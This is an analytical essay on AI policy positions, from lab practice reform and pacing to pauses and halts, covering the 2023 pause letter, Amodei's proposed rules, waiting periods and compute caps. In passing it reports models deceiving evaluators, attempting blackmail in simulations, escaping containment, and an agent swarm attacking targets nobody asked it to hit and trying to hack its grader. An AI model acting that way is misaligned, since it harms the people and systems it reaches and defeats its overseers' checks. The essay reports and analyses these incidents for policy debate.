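# Positions between reforming frontier AI labs and halting frontier development

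## The two poles and the five questions between them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the word "frontier" distinguishes the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology. People who think these systems could cause a catastrophe disagree about what to ask of the companies. Some want the labs to build more carefully, and others want them to stop building. A large group in between wants the labs to stop under certain conditions, but its members describe those conditions quite differently.

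In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, described the field's goal as superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. He added that nobody knows how to build it safely. The unsolved problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Developers can usually correct a weak system that pursues the wrong aim, but a system smarter than they are might hide the fault or resist a shutdown, in which case they may not get a second attempt.

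Real incidents now support parts of this story. TVW mentions reports of frontier models that violated their instructions during testing, and in some cases escaped containment and hacked real companies. In controlled simulations, models reportedly tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail a fictional supervisor. Staged blackmail is much weaker evidence than a real break-in, and none of these systems was a superintelligence. Scher also cited a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and put the median view at roughly a 10% chance that continued building kills everyone. That number is best taken as rough, since it comes from an advocate's one-line summary. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the premise. He thinks the takeover risk is overblown and fears centralized control of AI more. The others in this dispute accept the premise and disagree about the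 remedy.

One pole is practice reform, which means changing how a lab trains, tests, secures and releases models while it keeps building them. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) called the plans published by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the most detailed of this kind. The plans include outside evaluators inside the labs and pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth without stopping it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says Amodei "is not calling for a halt".

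The other pole is a halt, an open-ended stop to frontier development that ends only when there is justified confidence that the work can resume safely. MIRI wants a halt and has drafted an international agreement to bring it about. A pause is more limited, stopping specified frontier work until a stated time or until a stated condition is met. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

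### Camps, plans and denominations

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, divided the AI safety community into two camps in his post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* Camp A is "Race to superintelligence safely" and Camp B is "Don't race to superintelligence". He says people in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, and conclude that their own company or country should get there first. People in Camp B, he says, think the race itself is the danger, since it could end in extinction or in a world where most people have lost all say.

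Tegmark's main evidence was two public statements. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe to build and the public wants it. Tegmark offered it to the chief executive of every US frontier lab, and none signed. He also thought that Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favor binding standards like those drug companies face.

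The signatures are a less clear test than they look, though, because a missing name can mean several things. One commenter under Tegmark's post had signed in 2023 and would happily have signed the safety condition of the 2025 statement, but objected to the condition about public support, arguing that the public had also opposed seat-belt laws and the smallpox vaccine. Tegmark mentioned someone at a leading company who agreed with the statement but feared that signing would hurt his career.

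The link to policy has also weakened since. Huamani reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. On 30 November, Amodei asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The heads of two labs that Tegmark would place in Camp A now ask for binding law while their companies continue to develop frontier AI.

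Most people who replied to Tegmark agreed that his distinction was real but worried more about the effects of asking people to pick a side. The commenter Raemon feared that naming the groups would harden them, and pointed out that the scheme doesn't distinguish "never build superintelligence" from "don't build it until that is safe". Another commenter defended the split because it divides people, arguing that "AI safety" had become a shared name for those who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and those who are building it, which hid a conflict over everyone's survival.

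Several commenters argued that the two groups don't need to settle the "never" question yet, because both want the race to end soon and a government can later lift a ban. One gave the example of PauseAI and Stop AI, campaign groups that disagree on this question, though PauseAI, at least, regards them as being on the same team. This seems to be good advice for forming alliances but less good for drafting a rule for stopping. The rule has to state how the stop ends, and a lab or government will want to know that when deciding whether to accept it.

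Within days a rival scheme appeared on LessWrong, the forum where Tegmark had posted. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* replaces camps with projects:

- Plan 1 is to get international coordination that stops the race, and then to build aligned superintelligence later, from a better position.
- Plan 2 is to make the transition to superintelligence go well even if the race continues.

The change matters because one person can back both plans. Someone who thinks a treaty is very unlikely can still say publicly that one would be good. The writer also argued that Plan 2 gets much more money, so even someone who expects most of the benefit to come from Plan 2 may find that extra effort on Plan 1 does more good. The post gives no figures for the funding gap, so this part of the argument is hard to check.

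Some people work on Plan 2 because they sincerely think a stop is out of reach, while others have talked themselves into racing because it brings status. The writer feared that Tegmark's question, "which side are you on?", could push the first group closer to the second and make support for a treaty look like a sign of tribal loyalty.

One reply to *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that the two plans do conflict somewhat, because of what they signal. If hundreds of experts work on technical safety, the public may conclude that the risk is manageable, and people who want to race can ask why the experts aren't calling for a stop. Another commenter saw a more direct conflict, in that someone who has given up on ending the race has a reason to go faster. Nobody in the thread offered evidence on how the public interprets such signals. The thread also includes an easy partial remedy, which is for technical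 researchers to sign a statement in favor of stopping and then go back to work.

People were splitting the field in two before either scheme appeared. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, borrowed the names of Jewish denominations for the two sides in *Reform AI Alignment*, a blog post from November 2022. He called MIRI and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky "Orthodox" and counted himself and many researchers in universities and companies as "Reform". He listed eight contrasts between them. For example, the Orthodox feared a sudden jump in capability, while the Reform side expected a slow disaster. The Orthodox also saw little use in studying existing systems or in persuading the public, while the Reform side thought existing systems were one of the few places to test safety ideas.

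The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that four of the eight contrasts misdescribed the Orthodox view. Another reader scored his own beliefs as Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on the last. A commenter under a LessWrong copy, *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, thought the labels were useful only for tribal warfare. The labels are now of historical interest, because none of the contrasts settles when a lab should stop, and the one on public outreach is out of date, since a MIRI employee made the case for worry to TVW's viewers in 2026.

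### Why one line is too few

People who want a stop differ in several ways, and someone who holds a stronger position in one way may hold a milder one in another. Replacing the two boxes with a single scale from mild reform to a worldwide halt would therefore not capture their differences.

A single scale from reform to halt mixes up how much should stop with who has to stop first, so it can't always show which of two positions is more radical. Anthropic sits at the reform end, but The Business Times reported that in November 2026 the company decided to delay pretraining, the first large stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks. That is a small unilateral stop, meaning one by a single company or country that does not wait for others to agree. Someone at the halt end may want a worldwide halt but also think that a careful lab should keep going until there is a treaty, because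 a less careful rival would take its place. For now, that person asks less of Anthropic than the company has already done.

A threshold-triggered pause is just as hard to place. It is a commitment to stop if a model shows a named dangerous capability before adequate safeguards exist. Its supporters are content for labs to keep building until then. The rule is close to ordinary reform if the threshold is far off, but it amounts to a demand to stop now if a model has already crossed it.

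A small poll suggests that people's views do spread out like this. It appeared in a comment under a repost of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Of 39 votes, 13% were for never building artificial general intelligence, 26% for some form of pause now, and 21% for a pause at a particular event or threshold. Another 31% wanted other regulation, and 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe US lab. The person who reposted Tegmark's text objected that no large donors or leading organizations had voted, and with only 39 volunteers the percentages mean little. The categories are still informative, because Tegmark's line has no obvious place for the 21% who would let the race continue up to a point.

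### The five questions

A demand that labs stop, or might have to stop, contains a rule even when its supporters have not written one down. To be usable, the rule has to answer five questions:

1. What stops?
2. Who stops?
3. What triggers the stop?
4. Does it depend on others stopping?
5. What permits a restart?

A halt could cover training runs above a certain size, the release of finished models, or research into better methods, among other things. A rule against "superintelligence" is the hardest to apply. One commenter under Tegmark's post, who appears to work at OpenAI, objected that the word has no agreed definition and that nobody has said how work on superintelligence differs from work on AI in general. Tegmark replied that legal wording can wait until there is political will for a ban. That may be good politics, but it also means that two people can sign the same statement while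 wanting to stop different activities.

The choice also affects enforcement. According to Constantin's report, at the panel where Hendrycks asked for a pause, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". This objection is strong against a rule that covers all training on any computer, but weaker against one that covers only a handful of enormous training runs, since those need data centers that are hard to hide. The narrower rule would also miss more.

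The question of who should stop is easy to confuse with the question of whether stopping should depend on others. A campaigner who calls on every lab in the world to stop could mean that all of them should stop together, or that each should stop whatever the rest do. The writer Scott Alexander opposes the second position, under the label "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". The usual argument for the first is that competitive pressure makes stopping alone look pointless.

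The strength of that pressure is an open question. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked what exactly makes coordination difficult for Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk, who all say that AI is hugely dangerous and could presumably talk to one another. Her question is a good one for a pact among American labs. It applies less to an agreement with China, which would need governments to take part and some way for each side to check on the other.

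The trigger for a pause can be a date, a test result, an accident or the signing of a treaty, and people with the same fears disagree about how early it should come. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, criticized labs that experiment until their experiments become plainly dangerous and consider a pause only then. He compared this to braking with the front wheels already over the cliff. A commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed two considerations in favor of a later pause: political support for a serious pause may be impossible until there are truly frightening demonstrations, and a pause is more likely to go wrong the longer it lasts. If both are right, an early pause is safer but harder to get.

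The last question is the restart condition, or what must be true before the stopped work may resume. Work can resume after a fixed period, such as six months, whatever has happened, or it can depend on evidence that somebody has to judge. The 2025 statement had two conditions and no time limit, and the quarrel over "never" and "not until safe" was about this question. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* acknowledges in its footnotes that Plan 1 also leaves the question open, since a ban might or might not come with a safety project designed to end the ban.

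### The March 2023 letter, question by question

The best-known request for a pause seems simple but leaves much open. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares, and several researchers at DeepMind.

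*What stops?* The signatories called for a pause in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's newest model. Existing products could stay on the market, and other AI research could continue. The signatories did not say how to measure power. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested the total computation used in a training run as a proxy and said that a pause could apply above some threshold, but did not specify one.

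*Who stops?* The letter addressed "all AI labs", which in practice meant few companies. The institute wrote in the FAQ that its call concerned a very small pool of actors able to train such models.

*What triggers the stop?* The pause was to begin immediately, with no trigger that anyone could test. The signatories cited OpenAI's remark that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to create them. They said that point had come. They gave no measurement that a lab could check, so a lab could only accept or reject their judgment.

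*Does it depend on others stopping?* It mostly does. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. The institute believed that the labs wanted a pause but felt unable to take one alone, and that a common commitment would free them to do so. The letter does not say what a willing lab should do if its rivals refused and governments did nothing, which is what happened.

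*What permits a restart?* The letter sets both a duration and a condition. The pause was to last "at least 6 months", during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months is a short time to meet that standard, and the institute admitted in its FAQ that the wider measures it wanted, such as new regulators and a system of audits, would take longer. If only the duration matters, training resumes whether or not the protocols exist, but if the condition must be met first, the pause could last for years. In that case, the institute could no longer answer the worry about foreign competitors by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up.

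The letter's supporters never had to choose, because no pause happened. A year later, with more than 30,000 signatures on the letter, Aguirre wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. Governments had become more active. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the companies, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Gary Marcus gave the letter some of the credit for the attention to AI policy. But he had signed it himself, and ChatGPT was making AI a political subject anyway, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. The technology investor Reid Hoffman thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

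The experience changed what the institute asked for. By September 2023 Aguirre was talking about "slowing down" AI development and placing his hopes in the British summit. In March 2024 he concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on the companies.

The letter fits none of the four main positions neatly. It called for a collective pause with a fixed minimum length and no threshold, and it addressed both labs and governments. The table shows each position in its plain form, but actual proposals often combine one row with a cell from a neighboring row.

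| Position | What stops? | Who stops? | What triggers it? | Does it depend on others? | What permits a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice reform, with or without pacing | Frontier work as a whole continues; single training runs or releases may wait | Each lab for itself, or all labs in a country if the law requires it | Missing safeguards or a failed safety check | Better testing and security do not; a large slowdown usually does | The delayed step goes ahead once the safeguards are in place |
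| Threshold-triggered pause | Training or release of the dangerous model, and sometimes of anything stronger | The lab that made the commitment, or every lab under a law | A named dangerous capability that arrives before adequate safeguards | Not in the plain form; some versions make an exception if rivals continue | Safeguards adequate to that capability |
| Halt under an international agreement | Frontier development | All labs in the countries that join | The agreement takes effect | Yes | Justified confidence, by a procedure the parties accept, that work can resume safely |
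| Unilateral stop | Frontier development at one company or in one country | Whoever decides to stop | A judgment that going on is too dangerous | No | Whatever the stopping party sets, such as new safety evidence or an agreement with rivals |

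## Changing how labs build without stopping them

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the fullest case for slowing down without stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a federal law and listed steps Anthropic had already taken.

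Amodei thinks the size of the risk from AI depends mostly on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Some people instead talk as if building AI carried a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become "very small". If he is right, a careful company may do more good by building AI than by staying out.

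### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how one careful company can change an industry the "Race to the Top". It has four steps:

1. A lab adopts a responsible practice and publishes enough about it for others to copy.
2. Some researchers choose to work there because of the practice, and some customers and journalists favor the lab for the same reason.
3. Rival labs notice what they are losing and take an interest in the practice.
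4. The rivals adopt it, and a lab that doesn't now looks careless.

To encourage the third step, Amodei asks recruits who accept a job because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested. Amodei has a stake in this claim and gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on Substack as thezvi, likes the dynamic but argues that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practices it is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

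The best recent example of one lab copying another is the use of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a lab's systems and staff. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September, and OpenAI then did the same. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite outsiders in, because in July a swarm of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It's therefore hard to say how much recruits and customers influenced OpenAI's decision to copy Anthropic.

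Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He says that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, has made mistakes, and has at times given up revenue or a large part of its lead. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

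The strategy is also better suited to some practices than others. An outside audit costs a lab some money and causes some inconvenience, but recruits may like it. A lab that slows down, however, loses its position. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. This is a good reason for Amodei to ask for a law. In the November essay, he says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

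### Why he would slow down but not stop

Amodei's position hardened during 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing of advanced models. He still saw slowing down as a step for later. That month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted the option of a slowdown or temporary pause.

By September Amodei wanted labs to use that option, or at least the slowing half of it. He gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack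 and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

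He wrote in November that a full stop is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states is an objection to a stop by one company or by the United States alone. It is much weaker if China stops too and each side can check on the other. The other two reasons would apply even to a worldwide stop. Mowshowitz, taking up a request by Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined. Amodei's answer would show whether an agreement with China could change his mind about a halt.

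Competition with China also limits how far Amodei is willing to slow down. In his September essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He says this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But the benefit he hopes for comes from an extra year or two, so by his own numbers, the United States acting alone would use up its lead at about the point where that benefit begins.

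He would address this gap by widening the lead, mainly with export controls on chips, and by seeking some coordination with China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If nobody can say how large it must be, a policy of getting ahead first can delay pacing indefinitely.

There is some evidence that the American lead would shrink more slowly than simple arithmetic suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs about six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models. When American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to copy. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is in compute, the processing power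 that AI runs on, which he puts at about nine to one. Both arguments support Amodei's case for pacing, but they also weaken his case against going further, since a lead that survives a moderate slowdown might survive a longer one.

### Rules for conduct

The law that Amodei outlined in November has five principles, which he regards as a minimum.

1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents to the public.
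2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organizations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether its safety practices work as described.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* A company must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later models.
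5. *Pacing the frontier.* A government agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles regulate a lab's conduct, and the last two limit its speed. The conduct rules can delay a model that fails a test, but they don't limit how fast a lab can go if it passes every test. Lifland (2026) works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he supports all three conduct rules and directs most of his criticism at the speed limits.

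Anthropic shows why the distinction is needed, because it was still speeding up after it had become one of the most closely examined companies in the industry. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz discusses the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

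The same review is an early test of outside access. METR had enough access to publish a finding that alarmed many readers. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk were also redacted, so readers have to take part of the argument on trust. In his response to the November essay, Mowshowitz says that the labs are doing good things but are not granting the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators with limited access can still be very useful, though more to the company than to the public.

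Mowshowitz has a similar worry about risk assessments. He thinks they are valuable when a company writes them in good faith, but doubts that a legislator could specify one that a less willing company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety document to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in addition to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He reads the first as a submission for the law and the second as the one "for real".

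Using the power to block a model requires someone to judge what risk is unacceptable. Lifland expects these judgments to be contentious because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power, because he thinks companies are worse placed to weigh the dangers of their own work. Others distrust the regulator more. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan roundup of reactions, quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That seems too strong, because Lifland quotes Amodei asking for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, though a formal process would only partly address the concern.

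On 29 September 2026, Anthropic and five other AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on some of these reforms. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Accord broadens the race to the top, since several rivals accepted outside scrutiny on the same day rather than one by one under pressure from recruits and customers.

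However, nothing forces the companies to keep their word. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls the White House commitment voluntary and nonbinding, and says such self-regulation is tantamount to no regulation. A company that dismissed its auditor would embarrass itself but break no law. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei's November proposals go beyond the Accord in three ways. He wants risk assessments to cover models that a lab uses only internally, mandatory testing, and measures against full recursive self-improvement.

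### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic announced voluntary steps along with the November essay, and most concern its conduct. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

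Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. This does little to slow development, because a lab can still use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one, so capabilities inside the lab keep growing. ChinaTalk likewise doesn't count longer release delays as pacing. Holding back a release does protect the public from misuse, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the pause.

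Two of the steps do limit speed. One is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model for research on future models. The other is the six-week pretraining delay, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had caused the delay. He also said that the company, which will judge its own progress on safety, would extend the delay if that progress was unsatisfactory by January.

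Some critics doubted that the delay was a choice. Freedom Bunker reproduced a post accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. Outsiders can't easily tell a voluntary delay from an ordinary one. The staff transfers make the company's account more believable, and an embedded evaluator could settle the question by looking at the original plans.

### Waiting periods and compute caps

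Under a 90-day waiting period, a lab that finished training a model in March could study it immediately but could not use it to write code or run experiments for a more capable successor until June. Until then, its researchers would have to work with older models. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarizes the proposal in detail. The rule would probably have narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.

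The rule has benefits apart from the delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after a staff letter in favor of pacing, discusses a longer version in which labs may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would postpone the day when a model is capable enough to sabotage that research or to align its successor to itself. The public would probably also get each model before the lab's own researchers could use it to speed up their work, which would give society more time to respond. To check compliance, though, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

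Amodei's waiting period applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab that improves its models in many small steps might argue that no single step is significant. The rule could miss most of the progress it is supposed to slow unless the agency measures each new model against the last one that completed its waiting period.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a research compute cap, which would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making its AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under the cap, it uses 19% for research and 51% for customers. The cap would cost the company much less than leaving its data centers idle, because it could still earn money from its existing models.

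To verify the cap, a company would log every computing job, with details such as its owner, chip type and duration. It would convert the different chips into a common unit and use both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Sorting is the hard part because a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. In the site version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

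*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), judges caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. The post recommends both if they are politically feasible, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has larger effects later.

Amodei prefers his fifth principle to a compute cap. It would block the training or use of a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security. The AI Futures Project has described the attractions of tying the pace of development to risk. A constant cap gains most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is most useful late, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help with alignment. A rule based on risk also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs. But it relies on assessors who can measure risk accurately and resist pressure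 from the companies, and a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes.

Lifland prefers caps and now says that pacing through safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) is not the right approach at present. His view seems right for the next year or so, because auditors can already count GPU-hours, while nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a lab loses control of its model. If the science of risk assessment improves, Amodei's approach would waste less of the slowdown on models that pose little danger.

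### How much time the limits buy

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate the delays. Lifland uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human AI researchers, so AI research is fully automated. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI does more and more of the research and progress accelerates.

| Limit on speed | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Main assumption | Estimate from |
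|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | Applies throughout takeoff | Lifland |
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for "dangerous capabilities" in general | No separate figure | Other research continues | Lifland |

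These figures are medians from wide distributions. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the 60 to 90 day period are highly uncertain and calls their assumptions generous. Congress would have to pass the law almost immediately, and the rule would have to catch every small improvement, which Amodei's wording might not do. The 14-day estimate assumes that the policy lasts throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All the numbers come from one model, built by people who favor a much longer slowdown, and are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

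For both waiting periods, the estimated delay to the automation of AI research is about as long as the waiting period itself, and the estimated delay to the later milestone is nearly twice as long. A likely explanation is that using an older model slows research only a little while people still do most of the work, but slows it much more once AI does nearly all of it.

The six-week delay slows progress so little because the rest of the lab keeps working. Researchers go on testing methods and improving data with the help of existing models, and the run that starts in January benefits from whatever they have learned since November. The lab mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If, for illustration, that model would have made research 6% faster, the lab loses 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies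 to every new model. Lifland thinks his figure is slightly too low, but a small correction wouldn't change the comparison.

Amodei has called the same six weeks very substantial. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he acknowledges in his notes that continuing smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it. The two assessments concern different effects. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a competitor if a product arrives six weeks late, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay hardly changes the date on which somebody builds a dangerous system. Almost all the value of the six weeks lies in the secure clusters and alignment work that Anthropic plans to finish in that time, which may still make the delay worthwhile.

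Amodei's target was an extra year or two. The waiting period he suggests to start with would add two to five months, even on generous assumptions. The agency could lengthen it substantially, and blocking models at capability thresholds might add more, depending on thresholds that nobody has set yet. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway phase of recursive self-improvement, by about a year. That would reach the lower end of Amodei's target, but with the kind of rule he likes less. Larsen and Dean expect that even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use it to set up something more durable.

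### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz objects to the race to the top itself. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to race toward both. He considers Anthropic's own standard, the "top", "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, the strategy speeds up the dangerous race in exchange for getting other companies to copy insufficient precautions. He also cites Amodei's footnote against him, because a lab that can lead on safety from second place doesn't need to push the frontier.

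Amodei's best answer is that if Anthropic had never existed, the many other actors able to build powerful AI would be building it anyway, with fewer published safety methods to copy and less pressure to use them. He also expanded the standard in September by adding embedded evaluators, and in November he asked for a law that would make the best current practice a legal minimum, with states free to go further. A company outside the frontier could propose the same law, but it could not show that a leading lab can follow the rules and stay in business.

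The strength of this answer depends on how much partial precautions reduce the danger. If each additional precaution removes some of it, an industry that copies half of Anthropic's practices is safer than one that copies none, and Anthropic's presence may well justify the acceleration. If developers won't survive building superintelligence unless they first solve the problem of aligning it, partial precautions are worth much less and the lost time matters more. Better safeguards would have helped in the incidents so far, which is consistent with the first possibility, but those incidents involved systems that people could still shut down. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help. If he is right, the acceleration matters more than the improved practices, and Mowshowitz has the better argument.

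Amodei says Anthropic would stop if he turned out to be wrong. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes safe development is possible, or why he expects to notice and act if it isn't. The company's finances also make the promise harder to keep. The opinion piece in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The promise would be more convincing if Anthropic specified in advance what evidence would make it stop.

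## Pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold

Anthropic once had a threshold-triggered pause, a rule that it would stop if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. The rule appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. OpenAI has a similar policy, and some researchers want to extend the rule to every frontier lab, or to every country that signs a treaty.

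The rule is attractive because it burdens a lab very little until there is a danger. Rodriguez compares it to building a skyscraper. The builders can add floors as fast as they like, but if engineers find a crack in the foundations, building stops until somebody fixes it, whether that takes a week or years.

### How the rule works

A lab that follows the rule goes through five steps:

1. It names a dangerous capability.
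2. It tests each new model for that capability.
3. If the model has it, the lab compares the danger with the safeguards in place.
4. If the safeguards fall short, the lab stops training or releasing the model.
5. It resumes once the safeguards are good enough.

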